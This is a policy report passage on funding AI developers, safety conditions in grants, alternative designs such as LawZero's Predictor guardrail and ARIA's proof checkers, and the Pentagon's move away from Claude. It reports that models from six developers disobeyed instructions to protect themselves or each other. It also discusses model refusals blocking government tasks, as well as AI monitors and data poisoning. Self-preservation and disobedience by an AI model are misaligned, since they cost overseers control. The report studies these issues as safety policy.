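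The table compares the conditions in the contest's official notices with those in the tender's minimum requirements and security criteria.

| Condition | Frontier AI Grand Challenge | AI gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Open weights and architecture | No duty to publish models; open-source software preferred for running the site |
| Location and control | Developer established in the EU and under EU control | Site, core data and core operations in the EU; EU-controlled coordinator |
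| Legal compliance | AI Act | AI Act, data protection and cybersecurity law |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | None beyond the AI Act | None beyond the AI Act |
| Protection of weights | None beyond the AI Act | General information security, with no specific level for weights |
| Reports of model incidents | None beyond the AI Act | None beyond the AI Act |

Gigafactory operators must meet substantial security conditions. They must have certification under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, or a dated plan to get it. They must also screen all users, including the customers of foreign cloud companies. EuroHPC assesses whether operators can offer separate environments for sensitive work, including some disconnected from outside networks.

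But these rules mostly govern who uses the chips and which country's courts can demand the data. An approved European company could train a dangerous model in a compliant gigafactory. None of the conditions in the table's right-hand column would prevent this, so regulators would have to rely on the AI Act. EuroHPC also gives security little weight when choosing between bids that meet the minimum. Service quality, security and trustworthiness together get 15 of 100 technical points, or 6% of the first-stage score, the same as speed in standard tests of training and running models.

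### Standards that a grant could borrow

A funder can base its safety conditions on the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act. Under the chapter, the developer of a model with systemic risk should identify severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and test the model for them. It should then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and report its reasoning to the EU's AI Office. If somebody steals the model's weights, the developer must report it within five days. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) explains that signatories must also define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

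The code sensibly exempts developers from its security commitment for models that are less capable than one anyone can download. Apertus would easily have qualified, and EUROPA may too.

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and its heavier duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A subsidised newcomer will usually fall below both limits, but a government can put the same duties in a grant contract.

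Neither standard sets a detailed level of protection for weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research institute RAND Corporation, defines five detailed levels, based on the attackers each should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
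| 5 | Those states' top-priority operations |

A company with good ordinary security might reach level 2. For level 3, it has to keep all copies of the weights on a few tightly controlled systems, give far fewer employees access to them, and hire outsiders to attack its defences. The top levels require encryption that protects the weights even while the model runs, physical limits on how fast data can leave the system, and isolated networks. Funders cannot simply require level 5 of a new company, because RAND judged that it was not yet achievable and would take at least five years and help from national security agencies.

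European developers have less experience with such rules than American developers do. In December 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies, and none was headquartered in the EU. All of the policies except Naver's covered weight security, and Naver's omission shows that a well-resourced national champion can also leave it out.

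### Paying in stages

US semiconductor subsidies offer a precedent for enforcing such conditions. Under the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, the Commerce Department paid companies as they reached construction and production milestones. It could also take back an award if the recipient substantially expanded chip production in China or another "country of concern" within ten years.

A government can easily give up the conditions it attached to public money, as the US did with Intel. In August 2025 it converted Intel's unpaid grants into shares. Intel announced that the deal also removed the clawback and profit-sharing terms on the $2.2 billion it had already received. A government that owns part of a company, as South Korea plans to, also loses money when it penalizes that company. Withholding a payment is more reliable than recovering one, especially when an AI developer has already spent the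 money on computing.

In the gigafactory programme, public payments for hardware start only after a technical audit and continue for five years. Up to four fifths of the EU's money is for the second phase, so EuroHPC could still require model testing and better protection of model weights before committing it. But procurement law limits how far EuroHPC can change the terms after the bids are in, so it should have included these conditions from the start.

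### What safety might take from a fixed grant

Suppose a new developer gets €150 million and spends €50 million on staff, data and overheads, which leaves €100 million for computing. If every duty applies from the first day, legal compliance costs €6 million, testing €9 million and level 3 security €30 million. The total of €45 million is 30% of the grant and 45% of the computing budget. All these figures are assumptions, since there are no good public estimates for a company of this kind.

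Under staged duties, the developer first spends €15 million on basic compliance, simple tests and level 2 security. The heavier duties apply only if tests during training show that the model is approaching a dangerous capability that no open-weight model has. This second stage costs €45 million, instead of the €30 million it would have cost at the start, because adding security late is more expensive.

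| Arrangement | Cost of duties | Left for computing |
|---|---|---|
| No conditions | €0 | €100m |
| All duties from the start | €45m | €55m |
| Staged, threshold not reached | €15m | €85m |
| Staged, threshold reached | €60m | €40m |

If p is the chance of reaching the threshold, the expected cost of the staged version is 15 + 45p million euros, which is less than 45 million when p is below two thirds. For a developer starting well behind the frontier, p is probably much lower, so staging leaves it more money to build a useful model. Applying all the duties at once makes more sense for a developer that already has a frontier model.

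The funder would have to hold back €45 million until the tests. If the model stays below the threshold, the developer can spend the money on more computing, with another test afterwards. If it crosses the threshold, the money pays for security. Without the reserve, the developer would discover the danger just as it ran out of money, and would be strongly tempted to interpret the results in its own favour.

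The tests have to start before training ends, because the weights can be stolen before the official release. The contract should also suspend any duty to publish the weights once the model crosses the threshold. The amount of computing is a useful early warning, but capability is the better trigger, since a small model trained with better methods can be more dangerous than a large one.

### Do conditions protect the incumbents?

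Critics argue that safety conditions favour the companies that are already ahead. The €45 million in the example is 30% of the newcomer's grant but less than half a percent of the budget of a company that spends €10 billion. A large company already has lawyers, security engineers and testers, and may help write the rules. If the conditions drive out newcomers, the public money will have been spent without adding a lineage.

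This is a serious objection to applying every duty to every grant, but the EU's existing conditions probably exclude more newcomers than safety duties would. A group bidding for a gigafactory needs an average annual turnover above €200 million. Applicants to the Grand Challenge needed experience with models of more than 100 billion weights, which hardly any European company had. These rules screen out weak applicants, but they also favour established companies without making any model safer.

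Governments can lower developers' safety costs by providing some testing and security themselves. If three subsidised developers shared public testers and a secure computing facility, and the €39 million for testing and security were enough to serve all three, each would pay €13 million. Each would also spend €6 million on its own compliance, bringing its safety costs to €19 million and leaving €81 million for computing. Real savings would be smaller because each model needs separate tests. Gigafactories with disconnected zones for sensitive work would be an obvious place to start.

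However, sharing testers and a secure building makes the developers less independent. A test that misses a flaw in one model may miss it in all three, and one break-in could expose several sets of weights. Those who want to merge frontier projects for security would accept this to have fewer sites to guard. A funder that wants diversity can have the developers share the building and its guards but keep separate keys, administrators and networks, and can have a second group of testers check the most dangerous capabilities.

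## Funding AI built on different principles

Apertus and Motif 3 have their own weights, but they are the same kind of system as GPT or Claude. Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a type of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Their developers also train them the same way, first to imitate human writing and then, using rewards, to produce highly rated answers.

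If this recipe itself produces misalignment, adding another company that follows it gives little protection. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that it does. They think a model trained to imitate people plausibly picks up human drives such as self-preservation, and that rewarding it for pleasing evaluators teaches it to steer people. This might help explain why models from six developers disobeyed instructions to protect themselves or each other, but it can't be the whole explanation, because rates of misbehaviour differ enormously between models trained this way.

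Governments are now funding several alternatives to the standard way of building frontier AI. The Canadian non-profit LawZero is changing what a model learns to do, the UK agency ARIA is changing how people check a model's work, and the German agency SPRIND is open to almost any new approach.

### A different network trained on similar data

Changing a model's network may not change its behaviour much, even though it is the most obvious way to build something different. A diffusion language model, for example, starts with a text in which every word is hidden and fills in the words over several rounds, in any order, rather than writing from left to right. *Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents one called LLaDA, which has 8 billion weights and still uses a transformer to guess the hidden words. Its scores on standard tests were close to those of Llama 3 8B,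 a left-to-right model of the same size.

The new design did reduce one weakness. LLaDA beat GPT-4o at supplying the line before a given line of a poem, though GPT-4o was much better at supplying the next line. But similar test scores don't show whether two models get the same questions wrong. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that architecture affects this overlap, while Goel and colleagues' suggest that it may not.

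A new kind of network would probably have only a small effect, because two networks trained to predict the same text approximate the same thing and should become more alike as they improve. The new network might avoid a flaw in the old one's internal machinery, but not a flaw that comes from the data or the rewards.

### LawZero changes the objective

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, founded LawZero in Montreal. It launched in June 2025 with US$30 million and had raised more than US$35 million by August (Hemmadi, 2025, *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*). In February 2026, a joint declaration by Canada and Germany named LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation (Government of Canada, 2026, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*). LawZero announced that Nvidia donated computing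 in July and that the two governments committed up to C$300 million in September (LawZero, 2026).

LawZero is developing "Scientist AI", whose main component, the Predictor, is meant to estimate the probability that a statement is true given all the evidence (its posterior probability). An ordinary language model learns how a person would continue a text, so if most people repeat a falsehood, the most likely continuation is that falsehood.

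To make this possible, software first rewrites the training data as observations. If a web page states that a drug is safe, the data record that the claim appeared on that page on a particular date. Only measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. During training, the Predictor must also estimate whether each claim is true, because its truth would be one possible explanation of why somebody made it. A second component, the Explainer, proposes other explanations for the Predictor to assess. Developers never reward the Predictor, or choose between versions of it, based on what happens after they release it.

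The Predictor can then serve as a guardrail. Before another AI system acts, ordinary code uses the Predictor to estimate how much the action would increase the probability of a specified harm. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the code blocks the action.

Bengio and colleagues prove an upper bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

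They group all possible Predictors by how well each meets the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous Predictor would be at most one in a million. They argue that R is tiny because a serious harm would require many coordinated underestimates of risk, and that C is small because nothing in the training rewards such a pattern.

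The inequality follows almost directly from the definitions, so it is only as reliable as the estimates of C and R. The paper gives arguments for these estimates but no measurements from a working system. The inequality also excludes honest mistakes, malicious users, deceptive prompts and interactions between several Predictors. The paper sets requirements for the software that rewrites the data but doesn't supply a finished method. If LawZero used an ordinary language model for this step, that model's mistakes would enter the Predictor's training data.

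*AI and World Models* (2026) points out that Scientist AI will still consist largely of neural networks. Much of its evidence will also be human writing, which could include poisoned documents, though it would treat their contents as claims rather than facts. If the design works, one Predictor would be a valuable addition to a world of ordinary models. A second would add much less, because two Predictors with the same data and starting assumptions would have the same target probabilities.

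### ARIA changes how people check the work

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has given its Safeguarded AI programme £59 million, according to the agency's *Safeguarded AI*. The programme uses ordinary AI models to design software and control systems and to write mathematical proofs that the designs meet stated requirements. A small, trusted program then checks the proofs.

For a power grid, for example, engineers and AI agents would describe the grid mathematically and write a specification, such as an upper limit on the probability of a blackout compared with doing nothing. An AI model would then search for a certificate, a mathematical object that guarantees the specification. One example is a Lyapunov function, a quantity that keeps falling as the system settles, like the height of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. Finding a certificate may be extremely hard, but checking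 one is far easier. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's updated thesis, Ammann cites as a precedent seL4, a small, formally verified operating system core that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter.

A proof checker doesn't learn from text, so there is no reason to expect it to share a language model's flaws. The remaining risk lies in the specification and the description of the system. If the same model helps write both the software and the specification, it could miss the same danger in each, and the proof would be valid without ruling out that danger. The programme therefore funds tools that help people inspect specifications. Ammann concedes that the benefit still depends on how aligned and reliable the AI agents are.

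The programme has changed a great deal since 2024, when it aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only behind such checks. It had planned to give £18 million to one non-profit for machine learning, on condition that it had strong governance and security. Up to five teams got three and a half months to write full proposals, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* call. The programme's then director, David Dalrymple, cancelled the award shortly before applications closed. He explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire many of the necessary skills anyway, and that he thought it more likely than not that no team would win.

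ARIA moved the money to its proof tools. It later dropped a planned second phase of trials in areas such as energy and supply chains, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA said progress had disproved its hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Ammann, who took over as director, published the new thesis in May 2026. Every quarter, the agency now reviews applications from teams that build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate team attacks each system they verify. The programme ends in late 2027.

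These changes probably have not prevented a new lineage of models, since Ammann describes the £18 million as money for fine-tuning. ARIA is adding an independent check but no independent model, and the changes make its programme more dependent on frontier developers, whose models now do most of the searching.

### SPRIND changes whatever the applicants propose

SPRIND, Germany's Federal Agency for Breakthrough Innovation, is spending €125 million on its Next Frontier AI challenge. The winners should become at least three European frontier laboratories, according to SPRIND's *The Vision* (2026). Applicants had to promise at least a tenfold improvement in one important measure, such as energy or data use. SPRIND's *Next Frontier AI Challenge* (2026) excluded small improvements to transformers, copies of models like Llama and Qwen, and plans that relied mainly on greater scale.

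| Stage | Teams | Maximum per team | Ends | What teams should show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | €3m | February 2027 | First evidence for the idea and signs that it scales |
| 2 | 6 | €8m | October 2027 | Scaling confirmed or refuted, and 5–10 times better results on relevant measures |
| 3 | 3 | €15.5m | July 2028 | A working prototype, users testing it and long-term access to computing |

In July 2026 SPRIND chose ten teams from five countries. Two of the teams have not revealed their names. According to SPRIND's *Ten Teams Selected for Next Frontier AI* (2026), the teams' projects include robots that model their surroundings, systems that learn continuously, and AI for live streams of measurements. One approach is to train a model on the weights of other neural networks to make language models more efficient.

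These projects differ widely in how much independence they could add. A system that learns from sensor readings has little in common with a language model, but it can't do most of a language model's work. A model trained on other networks' weights could make existing lineages cheaper to run without adding a new one. SPRIND's tenfold rule doesn't measure independence, since a system could use a tenth of the energy and make all the same mistakes as current models. The first review in February 2027 would be a good time to start comparing the errors of the teams' systems with those of current models, at least on tasks that both can do.

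### When a weaker system is worth paying for

A government can treat this spending as a hedge, since it will probably get nothing but may get a system that works when the others fail. Suppose a widely used model has a 10% chance of attempting something disastrous, and another company's frontier model checks its actions. On its own, the checker misses 10% of such attempts. But the shared-cause fraction is one half, which here means that half of the attempts come from a cause that also blinds the checker. The chance of disaster is then

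0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 5.5%

A third frontier model with the same weaknesses would lower this only to about 5.1%. Now suppose that a research programme costs €200 million and has a 10% chance of producing a new kind of checker. This one misses 40% of attempts on its own, but only 5% of attempts come from a cause that blinds everything. If the programme succeeds, the chance of disaster falls to

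0.10 × (0.05 + 0.45 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4) = 2.5%

The terms in brackets are the cases where a single cause makes both checkers miss the problem, the cases where that cause affects only the frontier model but the new checker also misses the problem, and the cases where each misses it for separate reasons. If the programme has a 10% chance of success, the expected reduction is 0.3 percentage points, so the programme is worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than about €67 billion. All these inputs are assumptions.

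| New checker | Misses on its own | Shared-cause fraction | Chance of disaster | Damage that justifies €200m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, fairly weak | 40% | 5% | 2.5% | €67bn |
| Independent, very weak | 90% | 5% | 5.0% | €400bn |
| New design, old flaws | 40% | 50% | 5.2% | €670bn |

The checker in the last row performs as well on its own as the one in the first, but it is worth a tenth as much because it shares the old models' flaws. A funder that measures only performance could easily fund the wrong one. If the first programme's chance of success were 1% instead of 10%, it would need to prevent a disaster costing about €670 billion.

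A checker that catches 60% of bad actions must also raise few false alarms to be useful. A program that blocked 60% of all actions at random would catch as many bad ones and be perfectly independent, but nobody could use it. Even a 1% false alarm rate would block 10,000 of every million harmless actions, and operators might well switch the checker off. In Hossain and colleagues' mixed panel, adding weaker judges made the majority less accurate, so it is better to use a weak system to flag cases for closer inspection than to give it an equal vote.

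A fallback has to meet a higher standard than a checker. If half of the flaws that force a company to withdraw its main model also affect an alternative frontier model, switching to that alternative preserves half of the work on average. A system affected by only 5% of those flaws would have to be able to do at least 53% of the work to match it (0.95 × 0.53 ≈ 0.5). Scientist AI and ARIA's proof tools are therefore much more plausible as checkers than as replacements for a general assistant.

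### Lagging, adding danger and being absorbed

Many alternatives to transformers have failed to keep up, and all of these budgets are far smaller than what a frontier developer spends. SPRIND replies that copying is worse. In the announcement of the ten teams, Jano Costard, who runs its challenges, says that repeating what the leading laboratories did five years ago would leave Europe five years behind. The Next Web's *SPRIND opens applications for €125M competition* summarises a related argument, that European copies would lose on cost and speed. These are good arguments against copying, but they don't show that any particular new idea is likely to work. Private investors are also funding new European AI laboratories, including AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence. SPRIND answers that Europe needs thirty such bets rather than three.

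LawZero can tolerate a larger capability gap because its Predictor doesn't have to replace the model it checks. But the Predictor still has to interpret what that model is doing, which becomes harder as the gap grows. ARIA's approach best answers this objection, since a simple program can check a proof that only a very capable model could find.

Funding new kinds of AI could also be dangerous if it succeeds. SPRIND wants systems that "fundamentally surpass" today's, and its jury scores the approach, work plan, team and economics, with no separate criterion for safety. The agency justifies the challenge mainly by Europe's dependence on foreign technology, which doesn't address this danger. The challenge's three stages would suit safety conditions that grow stricter as a model becomes more capable.

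Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor has no goals, and that any part of the system that acts sits in separate code that people can audit. That addresses misalignment but not misuse. An accurate forecaster of consequences could help someone plan an attack, and anyone who stole the weights could run them without the guardrail. The original plan, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), lists helping to build superintelligent AI safely as one of three uses, so LawZero's success could speed up the development of the most powerful systems as well as restrain them.

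Large developers may also adopt whatever works. SPRIND tries to prevent this by taking no equity, letting teams keep their inventions and requiring them to have their headquarters in Europe, Israel or the United Kingdom. If a team fails to commercialise its results, SPRIND can require it to license them to others on fair terms for up to three years. But SPRIND plans to help each of the three winners raise up to €1 billion, eight times the budget of the whole challenge, and investors providing that much will probably influence what the winners do next.

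ARIA will publish its tools as open source, and Dalrymple hopes that frontier developers will use them to train models that are better at proofs, which would make the tools more useful. Wide adoption makes sense for safety, but if every developer uses the same checker, a flaw in it could cause failures at all of them. This risk is manageable for a proof checker small enough for experts to inspect line by line. A Predictor with billions of weights would need a second Predictor alongside it, trained on different evidence.

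## The Pentagon's change from one AI supplier to several

A large buyer can depend less on one model by keeping several existing ones ready for use. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had contracts with four leading AI developers by July 2025. But its classified networks depended on one of them, Anthropic. After a dispute over how the military could use Anthropic's models, the department spent much of 2026 replacing them.

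### Four contracts but one classified model

The Pentagon announced contracts with Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI on 14 July 2025, each worth up to $200 million (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*). The companies were to help build AI agents for military, intelligence and business tasks.

Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* describes Anthropic as the first AI company to meet the Pentagon's requirements for classified work, in late 2024. Until early 2026, its model Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on classified networks. Staff used it mainly to summarise large amounts of information, and it was not connected to weapons. Some accessed it through Palantir, a software company whose Maven Smart System supports intelligence analysis and targeting.

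The Pentagon nominally had four suppliers, but as far as was publicly known, its effective number of lineages on classified networks was 1. Unclassified work was hardly more varied. In December 2025 the department opened GenAI.mil, a portal meant for more than 3 million service members, employees and contractors, with Google's Gemini as the only model. Officials said that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would be added later.

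### The dispute over limits on use

The talks about adding Claude to GenAI.mil led to the dispute. The fullest public account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services.

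Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control lethal weapons without human supervision. It also thought that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. It accepted that the department makes military decisions, and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier if the two could not agree.

The department argued that it couldn't let a company decide which lawful operations its software would support. After US forces captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro in January, an Anthropic executive asked Palantir whether the forces had used Claude, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic described the question as routine, but the Pentagon took it as a possible threat to its access to Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the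 negotiations, later said he had feared the software might refuse a task in the next fight and put troops at risk. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, objects to a supplier becoming embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations".

Anthropic feared that Claude would do something badly wrong if the military used it in these ways, while the department feared that Claude would be unavailable when needed. A second model on the same networks would have largely addressed the department's concern but not Anthropic's.

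On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. Two days later the department's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until the start of September, to remove Anthropic's products.

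### Two laws and two opposite rulings

The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge its use of each in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the other law. According to MeriTalk, the two rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but free to work with other agencies, and contractors could still use Claude outside their Pentagon work.

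In her final ruling on 27 August, Lin held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. The law in her case covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and she found no evidence of such a risk. Once Anthropic has delivered a model, it cannot access, alter or shut down the military's copy. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. But Lin stressed that the department is free to choose its supplier.

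On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law, passed in 2018. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the majority saw "ample support" for the department's view that Claude posed a national security risk. The majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped government users from completing tasks. It also concluded that the department acted because Anthropic refused an essential contract term, not because of the company's opinions on regulation.

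The judges therefore applied different laws and also disagreed about the facts. Lin had considered one set of refusals, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and gave them little weight. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial model instead of the government version, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes US businesses to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (petition summarised in Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed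 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

### Seven months to replace one model

A source close to Palantir told Scientific American in March that removing one model and installing another was simple. The rest of the work was slower. A replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network, and Palantir had to rework Maven, which used prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude code, according to Reuters' *Palantir faces challenge to remove Anthropic from Pentagon's AI software* (2026).

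In mid-March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said it would take more than a month even to start moving away from the Anthropic tools in use for operations in Iran (Bloomberg (2026), *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*). In June the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI for its classified systems. On 10 September Michael estimated that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved. He said that everything on Maven had moved months earlier and that the rest would follow by the end of September (Vincent (2026), *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the BBC reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude, after missing its end-of-August target (정 (2026), *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*). The change took a little over seven months, with strong pressure from the top to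 hurry.

Other agencies cut off access much faster, but not because they were better prepared. The Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of Trump's order. The health department told staff on 2 March to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", work that an agency should finish before it has to replace a supplier.

Staff also had to relearn their tools. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that people who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes might keep looking for those while the new model made different ones. This is a side effect of diversity, because the more differently two models fail, the less a user's experience with one helps in checking the other.

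Michael says that the change has been a success, that Maven users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, and that they found Grok far faster than either. He is not a neutral judge, since he negotiated with Anthropic and wrote the memo that justified the designation. An anonymous official complained to Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. This is weak evidence that Claude is better than its replacements, because the official blamed the limits of GenAI.mil, which did not let users build agents, connect a model to their email or call it from other software.

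ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Michael said in September that relying on one model had been a mistake "independent of whether we had a dispute with Anthropic", because the Pentagon would have been stuck if its only model had fallen behind the frontier. He said the "number one idea" was therefore to get multiple models.

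### What a multi-vendor rule can require

Michael's reason is good, but buying several models does not guarantee that any of them can replace another. A rule requiring them to be replaceable could have five parts.

Awarding contracts to several companies achieves little by itself, as the July 2025 contracts show. A useful rule would be based on the number of models approved and running at each security level, since a company with a contract but no approval can't replace another supplier in an emergency.

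The government should own its prompts, workflows and records, and keep them in a form that other suppliers can read. A prompt tuned for one model may work badly with another, so the government also needs its own test tasks with known good answers.

Other software should send its requests through a common interface, an intermediate layer that can pass them to any approved model. Programmers can then switch models by changing one connection instead of hundreds.

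To **test its fallback**, the buyer should regularly switch off its main model for a day and measure how long changing over takes and how much worse the work gets. Without this test, nobody knows whether the other four parts work.

A buyer can cap the share of usage that any one lineage may have, applying the cap to lineages rather than companies. If the cap is a share c, the effective number of lineages is at least 1/c, so a 50% cap guarantees at least 2 and a 60% cap at least about 1.7. A cap also means using models that users like less for some work, so it makes most sense for work that would be dangerous to interrupt.

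The federal government's general rule on buying AI is memorandum M-25-22, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It requires agencies to protect themselves against vendor lock-in, where leaving a supplier becomes too costly, but gives them considerable freedom in how they do so.

| Part of the rule | M-25-22 as issued | The Pentagon in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
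| Several awards | Encourages competition, sets no minimum number | Four contracts, but one model known to be in classified use |
| Portable data and prompts | Calls for contract terms on portability | Maven's workflows needed rebuilding |
| Common interfaces | Encourages interoperability | No programming interface on GenAI.mil in September 2026 |
| Tested fallback | Not required | No alternative ready in February 2026 |
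| Cap on share | Not required | None announced |

The memorandum also exempts national security systems, where the Pentagon was most dependent on one company. An unnamed official told Vincent in August that the department would build an architecture that "prevents AI vendor lock". That is a sensible aim, but Hegseth's January order did not make it a condition of every AI contract, though it did so for the "any lawful use" clause.

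The same rules should cover the company that connects the models to their users. In March the Pentagon made Palantir's Maven a "program of record", which makes it easier to adopt across the military, according to Semafor's *Pentagon reportedly adopts Palantir as main AI system* (2026). If three models get their information through Maven, an error in Maven could give all three wrong information. Replacing Palantir might also be harder than replacing any of the models.

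### More lineages for the buyer, none for the world

The Pentagon has made its use of AI more varied. OpenAI, Google and xAI train their own base models, so three suppliers can mean three lineages. But if ChatGPT had 70% of usage, Grok 20% and Gemini 10%, the effective number of lineages would be 1.9.

However, the policy created no new base model, since all three families already existed. Military demand could help pay for new ones. Stone (2026), in *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*, found that small defence AI companies such as the 19-person Smack Technologies were suddenly getting calls from generals and investors. The Pentagon should require such companies to name their base model when they bid.

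By excluding Anthropic, the Pentagon gave up a fourth model lineage. Hegseth himself had told the company that Claude had "exquisite capabilities". The Pentagon may have lost more diversity than one lineage in four, because Claude and Gemini were the two models with unusually different errors in the study of 62 tasks, and it kept only Gemini.

The department could reply that a supplier it doesn't trust is itself a danger. If one refusal in the middle of an operation can lead to deaths, it makes sense to exclude a model that might refuse. This is a reasonable argument against relying on Claude for such operations, but a much weaker one against using it for logistics, translation or checking another model's work, where a refusal would do little harm.

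The uniform contract terms may also make the remaining suppliers more alike. All AI suppliers must now accept any lawful use, and a developer that wants military contracts has good reason to train its models not to refuse. If every developer does so, all their models might follow a forged order or a badly mistaken instruction that one of them would otherwise have refused.

So far this is only a plausible concern. The clause governs what a customer may do, and Lin's order describes Anthropic's own limits on military use as purely contractual, with no technical means of enforcing them. The terms have also varied somewhat. According to Scientific American, OpenAI signed a deal for classified networks on the Pentagon's terms within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, then added limits on surveillance after a backlash. With several models, the department could make use of their differences. If one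 model refuses a task, the software could pass it to another and alert a human supervisor to review the reason for the refusal while the work continues.

Using several suppliers has mixed effects on security. It protects the military against losing any one model, but officials have to vet each model separately, and Anthropic's clearance to support classified work took 18 months. They also have to monitor more models for dangerous behaviour. The financial cost is unclear. The original four contracts had a combined ceiling of $800 million, but that was for new applications, not for keeping a fallback ready.

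### Measuring shared errors before choosing a second model

Before signing a contract, a buyer can measure how much two models' errors overlap. Suppose an intelligence office has 1,000 past tasks with known correct answers, and its current model gets 100 of them wrong. The office tests two possible second models on the same tasks.

| | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it gets wrong | 80 | 120 |
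| Tasks it and the current model both get wrong | 60 | 20 |
| Shared errors expected if independent | 8 | 12 |
| Correlation with the current model's errors | 0.64 | 0.08 |
| Current model's errors that it gets right | 40% | 80% |

Model B shares more than seven times as many errors with the current model as an independent model would.

Model B would win an ordinary procurement contest because it makes fewer mistakes than model C. It is the right choice if the office only wants a replacement for days when its current model is unavailable. Model C is better if the office wants a second model to check the first, because the current model and C would both be wrong on only 20 tasks, compared with 60 for the current model and B. But checking with C would take more staff time. If the two models always give the same answer when both are wrong, analysts would have to settle 180 disagreements with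 C, compared with 60 with B.

Two models sometimes give different wrong answers, which alerts the analyst that at least one is wrong. The office should therefore count identical wrong answers separately, and give more weight to mistakes that could get someone killed. It also needs more than 100 tasks, because with 100 the shared errors would number about 6 and 2, and chance could easily explain the difference.

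Even 1,000 tasks reveal little about rare flaws. If a model never fails dangerously in 1,000 independent trials, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, and the tests would miss any hidden trigger that the tasks don't contain. For flaws of that kind, the buyer needs a record of each model's lineage.

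## Fighter engines and defence mergers: the record of keeping two suppliers

Long before its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had trouble with a sole supplier of jet engines. In the 1970s Pratt & Whitney made the engines for the Air Force's two new fighters, the F-15 and F-16. The Air Force paid General Electric (GE) to develop a competing engine and then bought both. The Pentagon later encouraged weapons makers to merge, and in 2011 it cancelled a similar plan for a second F-35 engine. Auditors recorded the costs of all three policies in unusual detail.

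### A rival for the F100

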